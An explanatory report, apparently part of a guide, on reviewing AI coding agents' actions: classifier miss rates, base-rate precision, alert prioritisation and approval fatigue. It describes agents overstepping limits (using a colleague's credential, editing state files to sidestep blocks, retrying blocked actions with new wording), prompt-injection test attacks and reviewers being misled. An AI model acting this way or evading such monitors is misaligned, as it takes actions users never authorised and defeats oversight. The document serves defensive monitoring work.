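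### How often the checks catch a leak

Anthropic and OpenAI have both tested their checks on attempts to send data out, but on different cases:

| Check | Test cases | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code auto mode, March 2026 | 1,000 synthetic data-leak attempts | Missed 5.7% |
| Claude Code auto mode, March 2026 | 52 real overeager actions of several kinds | Missed 17% |
| Claude Code auto mode, after changes | Synthetic attacks that Apollo Research inserted into real coding sessions | Missed 7%, down from 12% |
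| Codex Auto-review, April 2026 | Synthetic overeager actions | Denied 90.3% |
| Codex Auto-review, April 2026 | Synthetic planted-instruction attacks involving remote code, stolen secrets or uploads | Denied 99.3% |

Anthropic's 1,000 attempts included web requests carrying sensitive data and pushes to untrusted repositories, and many were disguised. The classifier's first stage, a fast filter, missed 1.8% of the attempts. A slower second stage then reviewed everything the filter had flagged. The full system missed 5.7%, so the second stage must have cleared about 39 attempts that the filter had caught. If a company could record the filter's results, the actions that the filter flagged but the second stage allowed would be a good set to sample, though the filter also flags many harmless actions.

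Detection rates depend heavily on the test set, so converting Anthropic's 5.7% miss rate to a 94.3% detection rate and ranking it between OpenAI's two figures would be misleading. The same Anthropic classifier missed three times as large a share of the real overeager actions, and OpenAI's 99.3% fell to 90.2% when Trębacz and colleagues included every category of attack. Both differences are larger than the gap between Anthropic's 94.3% and either of OpenAI's figures in the table.

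The sets also contain different kinds of harm. OpenAI's overeager cases mix unintended data transfers with weakened security and irreversible operations, and the post gives no separate figure for transfers. If each kind made up a third of the cases, an overall catch rate of 90.3% could mean that anywhere from 71% to 100% of the transfers were caught. With only 52 real cases, sampling error alone means the underlying miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

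Testing OpenAI's reviewer and Anthropic's classifier on the same cases would still test them on different tasks, because the reviewer is given more of the session. Codex also has a sandbox that stops many outward actions before the reviewer is involved, so the reviewer's score doesn't measure the whole product.

Tests by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, provide better evidence that the checks can improve. Anthropic strengthened its classifier mainly by giving it more context, such as the repository's visibility and rules on handling data. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic had no access to. It caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. The 12% and 7% in the table cover both these attacks and the ones Apollo had shared with Anthropic.

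Anthropic also commissioned a direct comparison from the testing company Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 planted-instruction scenarios ten times each. The harms included data theft, fraud and phishing. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Auto-review. However, only 0.09% succeeded against the latest Claude models without auto mode, so the test mostly measured whether the model followed the planted instructions. It provides very little evidence of how well auto mode catches a leak that a model does attempt.

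The Codex results are more informative about review. Without a sandbox or reviewer, 19.03% of the attacks succeeded, so using both prevented about 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. This is well below 99.3%, although the harms differed and OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review.

### Five outward actions in order

The actions below are invented. In each case, the company's reviewers have the request, the resolved destination and a description of the content.

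| Rank | Action | Destination | Content | Recipient | Authorisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Upload a customer export | The company's usual file-sharing service | 4,000 names and addresses | An account the company doesn't own | None |
| 2 | Publish an open-source package | The usual public registry | Code, plus a live access key | Anyone | For the code only |
| 3 | Email a supplier | A known address | A delivery schedule, plus the internal price list | The person the user named | For the schedule only |
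| 4 | Post a sales report after an internal upload failed; blocked | A public snippet site | Internal figures | Nobody, because of the block | For the internal drive only |
| 5 | Fetch a help page | A domain no agent has contacted before | The page's address, with no company data in it | The site's owner | Covered by the task |

The order of the top two is debatable. The upload ranks higher because it affects thousands of people and no later step can undo it. But a lone reviewer might reasonably deal with the package first, since a stranger could use the access key until somebody revokes it, which can be done within minutes. The user can ask the supplier to delete the emailed price list, and a business partner may agree to do so.

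The blocked post ranks below the three completed leaks because nothing left the company. It still ranks above the help page, since the agent may try again and the reviewer should look at its next few actions.

Ranking by how unfamiliar the domain is would put the help page first and the customer upload near the bottom, because the company's agents use that file-sharing service every day. If the record left out the receiving account, the upload could look just like the nightly backup.

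## Setting alert thresholds to fit the reviewers' time

Actions that score above the alert threshold go to a person, so the threshold determines how far down the ranked list a reviewer reads. A lower threshold catches more dangerous actions but raises more false alarms. Because nearly everything an agent does is harmless, the false alarms increase much faster than the catches.

### Why a good detector raises mostly false alarms

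Computer security researchers ran into this problem long before AI agents existed. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, introduces it with a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. Suppose 1 person in 10,000 has the disease. Out of a million people, the test finds 99 of the 100 who are ill but also gives a positive result to 9,999 healthy people. Someone who tests positive therefore has only about a 1% chance of being ill. Most people guess much higher because they overlook the base rate, which here is 1 in 10,000.

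Axelsson then imagines a small computer network that writes a million audit records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting about ten records. Grouping the records in tens gives 100,000 events, two of them intrusions. A detector that catches both and wrongly flags one harmless event in a thousand raises 100 false alarms a day. Its precision, the share of alerts that concern a real problem, is 2 in 102, or about 2%.

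Catching a larger share of intrusions barely improves precision, the share of alerts that are real intrusions. With one false alarm per 100,000 harmless events, precision is about 66% for a detector that catches every intrusion and 58% for one that misses 30% of them.

The same formula works for an agent's actions:

precision = *b* × *d* / (*b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

Here *b* is the base rate (the share of all actions that are dangerous), *d* is the share of dangerous actions the classifier catches, and *f* is the false-positive rate (the share of harmless actions it flags). The false-negative rate, the share of dangerous actions it misses, is 1 − *d*.

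### What Anthropic's second stage saves and costs

The second stage of Anthropic's auto mode classifier rechecks only what the fast filter flags, so it can remove false alarms but can't recover a miss. The filter leans towards blocking, and the error rates Anthropic published in March 2026 show how much the recheck changes:

| | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate, 10,000 real tool calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
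| False-negative rate, 52 real overeager actions | 6.6% | 17% |

The estimates in the first row are much more precise than those in the second. The 95% interval is about 0.3% to 0.5% for the 0.4% rate, which comes from 10,000 calls, and roughly 9% to 30% for the 17% rate, which comes from 52 actions. (No whole number of actions out of 52 gives 6.6%, so Anthropic probably averaged several runs.) An employee refused each of the 52 actions or somebody flagged it afterwards, so the set excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed. The classifier may do worse on those.

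Suppose a company's agents send the classifier 100,000 actions a day and 10 of them are dangerous. The 10 is an assumption.

| Per day | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions flagged | 9.3 | 8.3 |
| False alarms | about 8,500 | about 400 |
| Precision | 0.1% | 2% |
| Review time at five minutes per alert | 709 hours | 34 hours |
| Dangerous actions missed | 0.7 | 1.7 |

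Dropping the second stage would catch about one more dangerous action a day but add 675 hours of review, which would be impractical. Even with the second stage, review would take 34 hours a day, more than four people's full working day, and reviewers would spend 98% of that time on harmless actions.

The 0.4% is a much better result for blocking than for alerting. When Claude Code wrongly blocks an action, the agent usually loses one attempt and finds another way, but if the team turns that block into an alert, a reviewer also loses five minutes. So a company can reasonably let the classifier block all 408 actions and send only some to a reviewer.

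### How much depends on the base rate

Nobody outside the AI companies knows the real base rate. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) point out that the companies find overeager actions by monitoring their own traffic, which independent researchers can't use. Even the companies see few examples. OpenAI tests its reviewer agent partly on synthetic cases because its internal traffic contains too few of the rarer dangerous actions.

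Lim and Neo took 100 real coding sessions, cut each one partway through, and had another model continue it towards a situation where the agent might overstep. In one situation, the agent's own login failed and a colleague's credential was in a nearby file. In another, the file it needed to edit was read-only. Across three models and three situations, the agent overstepped in 1% to 94% of runs. The researchers chose situations that encourage overstepping, so these aren't base rates. The situation affected the overeagerness scores more than the choice of model did, so a company's base rate probably depends a lot on how often its agents run into read-only files and failed logins.

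The table shows what happens to the full pipeline if the true number of dangerous actions differs from the assumed 10.

| Dangerous actions per 100,000 | Alerts | Precision | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 401 | 0.2% | 0.2 |
| 10 | 408 | 2% | 1.7 |
| 100 | 483 | 17% | 17 |
| 1,000 | 1,226 | 68% | 170 |

To find out whether its agents attempt one dangerous action a day or ten, a team has to read a sample of alerts and count how many were justified. It can't tell from the alert count, because the daily totals in the two cases differ by only seven.

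The last row can help a team set thresholds. If 1 in 100 actions is dangerous in sessions where a login has just failed, two thirds of the alerts from those sessions will be real, with the same classifier and error rates. The team can therefore set a lower threshold for those sessions than for sessions that are going smoothly.

### The stress test that found 81%

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode independently and found a much higher miss rate. They wrote 128 prompts that made the user's goal clear but not the exact target, the reach of the action or its risk. BestHub's summary of the study, *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, lists the tasks as cleaning up branches, cancelling jobs, restarting services and clearing out build artefacts. The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the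 unsafe ones (95% interval 73.8% to 87.4%).

Ji and colleagues put the gap between 81% and Anthropic's 17% down to a different workload and don't claim that the figures conflict. (They do describe the 17% as a rate on production traffic, which is slightly wrong. Anthropic measured false positives on ordinary traffic, but false negatives on the 52 selected actions.)

Part of the difference is that many of the actions never reached the classifier. Of the 253 actions, 93 were edits to files inside the project, which auto mode allows without review. BestHub reports that, overall, auto mode blocked 27 unsafe actions and allowed 115, and blocked 22 safe actions and allowed 89. These counts and the published rates imply that 51 of the 115 unsafe actions it allowed were project edits. When the agent didn't have the command-line tool it expected, it often edited the file that held the system's state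 instead. This happened most in the artefact task, where auto mode missed 92.9% of the unsafe actions.

That route may be less common in real work, because the state of a live job is usually stored on a cluster, not in a project file. But many companies keep server and network definitions in their repositories, and changing the classifier's threshold won't catch edits that the classifier doesn't receive.

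The classifier also missed 70.3% of the unsafe actions it did judge. The prompts probably explain these misses, since the classifier's usual weakness is judging consent and Ji and colleagues made consent unclear in every case. According to BestHub, it did worst when an action touched a single object, missing 94.4%, and somewhat better on broad selections, missing 77.6%. Single-object mistakes may be harder to catch because deleting the wrong branch looks much like deleting the right one.

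Labelling could also explain some of the gap. BestHub reports that a Claude model, with human checks, decided which actions were unsafe, and a stricter judge would have counted more misses. The classifier has also changed since April. In Anthropic's August tests, it missed 11% of planted dangerous commands, though those commands don't resemble the ambiguous requests that Ji and colleagues used.

In the stress test, 27 of the 49 blocks were justified, a precision of 55%. That is far above the 2% in the worked example, even though the classifier had much higher rates of both kinds of error, because 56% of the actions in the test were unsafe. With the same error rates on the company's 100,000 daily actions, the classifier would catch about two of the ten dangerous ones and raise nearly 20,000 false alarms. Before expecting the high precision reported in someone else's test, a team should find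 out what share of the actions in that test were unsafe.

### Finding the actions that raised no alert

The 1.7 dangerous actions that get past the classifier each day are a harder problem than the 400 false alarms, because they are mixed in with about 99,600 allowed actions and nothing prompts anyone to look at them.

Suppose the team can do 100 five-minute reviews a day, a little over eight hours' work. If it reviews only randomly chosen allowed actions, it can expect to find one dangerous action about every 590 days. It will find them much more often if it can narrow the search.

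| Where the 100 daily reviews come from | Actions in the group per day | Dangerous ones among them | Average wait to find one |
|---|---|---|---|
| All allowed actions | 99,600 | 1.7 | 590 days |
| Actions the fast filter flagged and the second stage cleared | 8,100 | 1.0 | 78 days |
| The 1% that the ranking criteria select | 996 | 1.4 | 7 days |

The second row follows from Anthropic's published error rates, but a company can use it only if it can record the filter's answers. The third row assumes that the ranking criteria for damage and outside communication pick out 1% of allowed actions and that this 1% contains 80% of the misses. The exact share isn't critical, since the wait would be 12 days if the selection held only half of the misses. All three figures assume that the reviewer recognises a dangerous action on reading it, so the real waits will be longer.

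A team should test the 80% figure on past incidents that the classifier missed, by counting how many the criteria would have selected. Incidents that the classifier caught are a poor substitute, because the ones it misses tend to be actions that looked as if the user had agreed to them. Criteria that rank an action lower for apparent consent will probably miss the same ones. It is safer to select actions by what they changed and where the data went.

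### Grouping alerts by session

Reviewers can save time by reading a session once instead of opening its alerts one by one. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, an article published by Anthropic, reports that at the technology company Gusto roughly 10% of session transcripts since mid-May 2026 contained an auto mode denial. If the 100,000 actions came from 2,000 sessions and the same share contained a denial, the 408 alerts would fall in 200 sessions, about two in each. At seven minutes a session, the review would take 23 hours instead of 34.

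False alarms alone could produce Gusto's 10% figure, which Vorwerck treats as evidence that the classifier is useful. With a false-positive rate of 0.4%, a session in which the classifier judges 26 harmless actions has about a 10% chance of at least one wrong block. The classifier may still be useful, and one Gusto engineer says the few blocks he saw made sense. Somebody would have to check how many of the denials were justified to find out, and the article gives no count.

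Grouping alerts means waiting to see what else happens in the session. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* studies policies that set a waiting time before a response, and it treats acting on every signal as too costly when intrusions are rare. A blocked action didn't run, so its alert can usually wait until the session ends, but an allowed action that is still sending data needs a response before then.

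A session should also move up the queue when a blocked action is followed by a similar one that went ahead, because each new attempt gives the classifier another chance to make a mistake. If its errors were independent, an action it misses 17% of the time would get through within three attempts 43% of the time. Most second attempts are harmless, however. In OpenAI's internal use, Codex went on to find an acceptable solution after more than half of its denials. The reviewer therefore has to compare the two actions to see whether the agent changed its approach or only its wording.

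### Limits on repeated denials

Claude Code's limits of 3 blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session can also serve as alerts. Users can't change either limit, and auto mode resumes once they approve the prompted action.

Three blocks in a row are much stronger evidence of an underlying problem than a single block. If false alarms were independent, a run of three would occur about once every five months at the company's 100,000 actions a day, so a run nearly always has a shared cause. The agent may be pushing repeatedly for something the user wouldn't want, but Anthropic says repeated blocks usually mean the classifier is missing information about the company's systems. Both causes are worth a reviewer's time. In the second case, an administrator can add the missing service to the trusted list and prevent the same false alarm in every later session.

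Reaching the limit of 20 blocks is weaker evidence of a problem in a long session. An overnight run in which the classifier judges 5,000 harmless actions will produce 20 false alarms on average. A reviewer should compare the number of blocks with the number of actions before treating such a session as suspicious.

Unattended runs need their own alert. Claude Code originally ended an unattended run that reached either limit, but according to Anthropic's current documentation, it now refuses the blocked action and lets the agent keep working. Without an alert, nobody may learn that the run reached the limit.

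Some blocks don't count towards the limits, for instance when a separate safety check refuses the classifier's own request. In Codex, the list of denials that a user can approve for a retry holds only the ten most recent in a thread. A team that wants to count blocks should therefore use the exported events.

### A rule for what to review first

Once the alerts are in groups, the team needs one number to sort them by. A simple rule is:

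priority = probability that the action was unauthorised × damage that a prompt response could still avoid / minutes of review

Dividing the damage each review would avoid by the minutes it takes helps direct reviewers' time to where it avoids the most damage. A reviewer could close three simple alerts in the ten minutes that one complicated alert takes.

The team can estimate the probability from its own past alerts. If 6 of the last 20 alerts of a given type turned out to involve unauthorised actions, 0.3 is a reasonable starting point.

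The damage needs a scale that supports multiplication. Anthropic's severity scale from 0 to 10 puts harms in order, but leaking all of a company's source code is far more than 10/7 times as bad as deleting some production rows. Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ajar*, a test of how much unneeded access an agent's safeguards leave open, use weights that triple at each step:

| Unneeded action | Weight |
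|---|---|
| Reversible read or draft that affects only the user | 1 |
| Reversible action that touches a third party | 3 |
| Irreversible action that affects only the user | 9 |
| Irreversible action that touches a third party or money | 27 |

A team could reasonably pick a steeper scale than tripling. But writing the weights down at least lets reviewers argue about them once instead of at every alert.

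Here are three invented alerts, with the damage on that scale:

| Alert | Probability unauthorised | Total damage | Still avoidable | Minutes | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent created an open link to a customer export 20 minutes ago, and nobody has used it | 0.3 | 27 | 27 | 10 | 0.81 |
| Auto mode blocked an agent from discarding a developer's uncommitted work | 0.6 | 9 | 0.9 | 3 | 0.18 |
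| An agent deleted a customer table yesterday, and there is no backup | 0.9 | 27 | 1 | 15 | 0.06 |

Sorting by probability alone would reverse this order. The link comes first because closing it now prevents nearly all the harm. The 0.9 for the blocked action is based on an assumed one in ten chance that the agent destroys the work some other way.

The deleted table ranks low because an hour's delay changes very little, even though it is almost certainly the worst thing that has happened. The company still has to investigate it and perhaps tell its customers, so it belongs in a separate list of investigations with deadlines. That way, reviewers don't keep postponing it to handle quick alerts.

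An alert's priority can go out of date. If a stranger downloads the customer export, closing the link might prevent only a ninth of the harm, so the alert's priority would drop to 0.09, below that of the blocked action. The ranking software should recalculate the list every few minutes, or whenever a new record arrives for the same session.

The rule also helps divide reviewers' time between blocked and allowed actions. In the worked example, a typical blocked action is about 15 times as likely to be dangerous as a selected allowed action (2% against 0.14%). A reviewer should still take the allowed action first if reviewing it could prevent more than 15 times as much damage. That will often be true, because the block has already prevented most of the harm.

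### Actions that should bypass the score

The rule doesn't work for rare actions that could ruin the company. Suppose an agent is about to delete the only backups of the production systems, the chance that nobody authorised it is 1 in 1,000, and a review takes ten minutes. With a weight of 27, the priority is 0.0027, which puts the alert near the bottom of the list. If somebody argues that losing every backup deserves a weight of 100,000, the priority becomes 10 and the alert moves to the top.

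The company can't measure whether the chance is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000, because it has only 52 known incidents of all kinds and has presumably never lost all its backups. The rule also works by reducing average losses over many alerts, which makes sense only for losses the company can survive. It's better to write a short list of actions that a person must review whatever their score.

Reviewers should check most of these actions before they run, and an ask rule in Claude Code can enforce this even in auto mode. Claude Code itself prompts the user or refuses in every mode for a few commands, such as deleting the whole file system or a user's home folder, although users who turn off permission checks can also turn off that prompt.

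Companies that use auto mode already make such exceptions. At Gusto, an engineer leaves auto mode when a session touches production infrastructure and checks each call by hand. Vorwerck also describes engineers at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, who ban the most dangerous commands outright, and a manager at the healthcare company Garner Health who stops auto mode from approving messages to other people.

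The list has to stay short. If it covered 1% of the company's actions, it would produce 1,000 mandatory reviews a day, and the reviewers would be no better off than with the classifier's alerts. A small team can realistically handle ten reviews a day at ten minutes each.

### Dividing the day

A fixed threshold produces too many alerts on a busy day and too few on a quiet one. *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* (2019), a paper on prioritising security alerts, criticises an earlier method for choosing a strict order before anyone knows how many alerts will arrive, and for finishing every higher-priority alert before starting a lower one. A flood of one type of alert could then use up the whole day. It is safer to set aside time for each type of review and let the threshold move. With 500 minutes a day, the split might be:

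| Type of review | Minutes | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | 100 | 10 at ten minutes each |
| Highest priority, blocked or allowed | 300 | about 60 at five minutes each |
| Random allowed actions | 100 | 20 at five minutes each |

The threshold for the middle row is then the score of that day's 60th alert. If the mandatory reviews overrun, the extra time should come from the middle row rather than the random reviews, because random reviews are the easiest to drop and nobody would notice their loss for months.

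Twenty random reviews a day can catch problems that the criteria don't cover at all. Suppose an update to a common tool makes it save files to the wrong account in 1 of every 200 actions, and no criterion selects those actions. The random reviews would find one in about ten days, while a team that read only high-ranking actions might never see one. Random reviews are far less useful for finding the 1.7 daily misses, because at twenty a day they would take about eight years to find one.

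Random reviews also check the classifier, but only roughly. If the team reads 5,000 random actions in a year and finds nothing wrong, it can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.06% of allowed actions are dangerous. That could still mean as many as 60 dangerous actions a day, so the result wouldn't confirm the estimate of 1.7.

Reviews should be hard to predict if somebody may be trying to avoid them. An employee who knows that reviewers never open small file edits could use an agent to do damage through those edits. *Get Your Workload in Order* (2018), which studied audits of databases in healthcare and finance, sets how much of a fixed budget each type of alert can use and how much each review takes, then randomises the order of review. A team can get much of the same benefit by choosing its 20 actions at random each day from every type of action, including the project edits that skip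 the classifier. Whenever a random review finds a dangerous action that the ranking criteria missed, the team should add a criterion that would have selected it and search the past month's records for similar actions.

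## How alert fatigue arises and what reduces it

Reviewers pay less attention as alerts accumulate, most of them harmless. This decline is called alert fatigue, or approval fatigue when the person is answering approval prompts. A plan of 90 reviews a day doesn't account for this decline, because it depends on the reviewer reading the last record as carefully as the first.

Dangerous actions are rare, so a developer who reads every prompt carefully seldom catches one. If 1 prompt in 10,000 concerns a dangerous action, a developer who answers 50 prompts a day will see one about once in 200 working days. The developer also has other work to finish, and approving a harmless prompt lets the agent continue at once, while refusing it causes a delay of several minutes. Approving a harmful prompt may have no visible effect for weeks, and by then nobody may connect the damage with the approval.

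Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, distinguish two explanations for alert fatigue. One is overload, where people get too many alerts and have too little time to pick out the useful ones. The other is desensitisation, where the same alert loses its effect through repetition. People may also learn to respond to a signal about as often as responding has been useful. If so, fatigue is partly a reasonable reaction to poor alerts, and telling reviewers to concentrate won't help much.

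### Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers

The most direct evidence on agents comes from Anthropic, which hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so nothing dangerous could run.

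Testers stopped the command in 143 of the 1,053 sessions, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that a tester approved, while testers blocked 6 that it allowed. The remaining numbers follow from these:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

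Testers stopped only 6 of the 116 commands (5%) that auto mode's classifier missed, compared with 15% of those it blocked. Requiring a tester's approval as well as the classifier's would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Testers also caught fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Fatigue would produce this decline, but fresh testers already missed about 83% of the commands, so most of the failure had some other cause. Perhaps they didn't recognise the danger, were used to clicking through prompts at work, or cared little about a codebase that wasn't theirs. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomised when the dangerous prompt appeared. If it didn't, some of the decline could come from differences between testers who saw few prompts and those who saw many.

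The company was testing its own product and published the result when it announced that auto mode would become the default. It reports no false-positive rate, which matters because a reviewer who refused every command would have scored 100%. The testers also had another task to do, whereas a security reviewer's job is to read alerts, and they can look up evidence. So 5% is a poor estimate of what a tired security team would catch, though such a team probably also catches less as it tires.

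People did much better in a smaller experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without professional software backgrounds supervise a simulated day of 18 agent actions, 7 of which went beyond the user's request. One group approved each action, another relied on automatic review, and a third wrote standing rules in advance. The published figures imply that people approving each action blocked roughly 60% of the overreaching actions and automatic review blocked roughly 54%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

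The two experiments are compatible. In Yan's, the day ended after 18 actions, nearly two in five of which were overreach. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous prompt, sometimes after more than 50 others. People probably supervise reasonably well when problems are common and sessions are short, but agent monitoring rarely meets either condition.

### What approval rates can show

Anthropic reports that people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in ordinary use, and suspects that many of them click by reflex. (It earlier reported roughly 93%.) The approval rate alone can't show this, because nearly all the commands are harmless and a perfectly attentive user would also approve nearly all of them. OpenAI's reviewer agent, which doesn't get tired, approves about 99% of the requests it receives.

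Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, which suggests that they read them. But a plan offers more to disagree with than a command such as `npm test`. Users may reject a harmless plan because it solves the wrong problem or uses the wrong library. The gap between the 3% and 39% rejection rates therefore reflects differences in both how much attention users pay and how often they have something to object to.

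In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests in public projects over seven months. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the early part of each person's record to 36.8% in the later part. Comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of their reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth. The pull requests didn't get smaller, and approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period.

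Yu and colleagues think habituation best explains the rise in approvals, partly because the reviewers whose approvals rose also tended to comment less. The drop in comments is weaker evidence than it seems, since reviewers have less to comment on when they approve a change. Approvals may also have risen because the agents improved, and the researchers did not measure code quality directly.

### Security analysts and doctors

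Security operations centres, the teams that review an organisation's security alerts, have a similar problem. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21. One lead analyst estimated that 99% of the alarms their team generated were false positives, and said the team still had to look at them. In the survey, one respondent found a real threat in 1 of every 100 alerts, and another in 50 of every 200.

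Most of these supposed false positives were what one interviewee called benign triggers, where the rule works as written but the activity is legitimate. For example, one customer sold an item called a drop table. "Drop table" is also the command that deletes a database table, so every sale set off an alarm for a database attack, and the analysts couldn't turn the rule off.

Agent monitoring will probably produce many benign triggers as well. An agent that clears up its own old jobs is still deleting jobs, so even a more accurate deletion detector would flag it. A reviewer needs context to close the alert quickly, such as a record of which jobs the agent created. The people involved also have to share such context. One team in the study investigated a flood of unusual network traffic before learning that colleagues had installed a new security tool without telling them.

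Some centres judge analysts by how many tickets they close, which rewards quick dismissals. Analysts who monitor other companies can face the opposite pressure, and send the customer too many alerts because they pass on anything suspicious to avoid looking incompetent. Escalated alerts can still be ignored. Alahmadi and colleagues recall the 2013 theft of card data from the retailer Target, where a detection tool found the malware and a team in Bangalore escalated the alarm, but the team in Minneapolis took no action.

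*Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (2026) cites a 2025 review of security alert fatigue by Tariq and colleagues in *ACM Computing Surveys*. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) reviews automated screening from 2015 to 2026. But medicine is a good place to measure how people respond to growing numbers of alerts, because clinical software records both the alert and the response.

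Ancker and colleagues analysed more than 1.2 million reminders about recommended care sent to 112 primary care clinicians. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one they received per visit. They were also 10% less likely to accept one for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. The number of patients a clinician saw made no measurable difference.

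These results favour overload over desensitisation. Only one of the six new reminders showed an early peak in acceptance followed by a drop. It was for flu vaccination, and later patients had probably been vaccinated elsewhere. Six reminders is a small sample, and monthly averages can't show a decline within one afternoon, which is closer to what Anthropic measured. The study also couldn't distinguish justified overrides from mistakes.

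Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 junior doctors in Australia for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*. One compared clearing alerts to "whack-a-mole". Some became more careful after making an error or changing role, but the old habit tended to return. Others said they could recognise familiar alerts at a glance without feeling fatigued, and that some alerts they dismissed quickly were still useful.

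The finding about repeats probably applies to agent alerts too, since a reviewer gains little from the tenth identical alert. The acceptance rates don't transfer, because a doctor who overrides a drug alert often knows something about the patient that the software doesn't, while a security reviewer usually knows less about the task than the user who assigned it. This makes a reviewer's quick dismissal harder to defend than a doctor's.

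### How tired users change the controls

People tired of prompts can also change the settings to stop them. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's terminal version had written a standing rule to allow some shell commands. The company says 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% allowed any command for an interpreter such as Python, which in practice permits nearly as much. It is unclear whether these two percentages refer to all users or only those with a rule. If they refer to all users, almost everybody who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one. The share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks.

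According to the same figures, 62% of users went further and either used the mode that bypasses permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a nursing review, similarly describes hospital staff who deliberately disabled alarms because of earlier fatigue.

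*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming files and found that automatic approval contributed to 80 of them. The study covers only harmful cases, so it can't show how much automatic approval raises the risk of harm. Fatigue also isn't the only reason people choose automatic approval. Anthropic found that experienced users approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users but also interrupted the agent more often, which suggests that they supervise the whole task instead of each step.

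Broad permission rules reduce the number of prompts, and a company that tracks only that number could mistake the drop for an improvement. Auto mode suspends rules broad enough to allow arbitrary code to run, but they stay in the settings file and apply again as soon as the user changes mode. Reviewers should therefore check sessions in which the user switched out of auto mode on a computer with such a rule.

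### Fewer prompts

Anthropic noticed approval fatigue within weeks of Claude Code's launch and first responded with a sandbox, which reduced permission prompts by 84%. The sandbox's limits also apply when the user is tired, whereas even carefully designed prompts depend on the user's attention. But the company doesn't report whether users read the remaining 16% of prompts more carefully. The sandbox also introduces a new risk, because an agent working inside it can ruin a day's uncommitted work without asking for approval.

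Automatic review removes most of the other prompts, and in the experiment it caught far more than people did. Its main drawback is reliance on one model. A classifier can make the same mistake in every session across a company, and users who no longer expect prompts may not notice. Trębacz and colleagues report that both automated and human testers found ways to mislead OpenAI's reviewer into approving commands. A second model from another developer might miss different actions, but it would add false alarms. Random human reviews are another check, provided the reviewers aren't also fatigued.

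Asking about more actions can make the outcome worse. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches this conclusion by modelling a reviewer who tires, without testing real people. The decline in Anthropic's experiment allows a rough version of the calculation. Assume a person stops 17% of dangerous commands among the first 50 prompts of a session and 5% after that, and that dangerous commands can appear anywhere:

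| | Selective guard | Strict guard |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts per session | 10 | 200 |
| Share of dangerous actions that reach the person | 60% | 90% |
| Share of those that the person stops | 17% | 8% |
| Share of all dangerous actions stopped | 10% | 7% |

The strict guard interrupts the user 20 times as often as the other guard and stops fewer dangerous actions. Both perform poorly, so neither should be the only protection.

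### Larger decisions and better ranking

Approving a plan replaces many small decisions with one larger one, and users appear to read the plan. But the plan may omit the harmful step, or the agent may depart from the plan. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, points out that agents can stay within their permissions and still exceed what the user intended. Approving a plan should therefore not count as approving every later action.

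Standing rules also seem to combine many decisions into one, but they did badly in Yan's experiment. Prompts fell from 18.0 to 10.9, but participants using standing rules blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than those who approved each action. Once setup time was included, the rules didn't reliably save time. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions, and then approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead. The study shows that fewer prompts don't always lead to more careful answers, but it can't show why the rules did worse, because the groups differed in several ways.

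Better approval prompts might reduce alert fatigue. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* links 31 of its 290 reports to prompts that showed a command but not its effect on files. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine but can run anything in the script. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests showing whether the user could recover from the action. It also warns that more transparency doesn't always make oversight easier. Users may skip a long explanation, so a short line such as "deletes 300 files, no backup" is probably better.

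For a security team, the equivalent remedy is to rank and group alerts. Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, scored alerts on five features:

- the severity assigned to the detection rule
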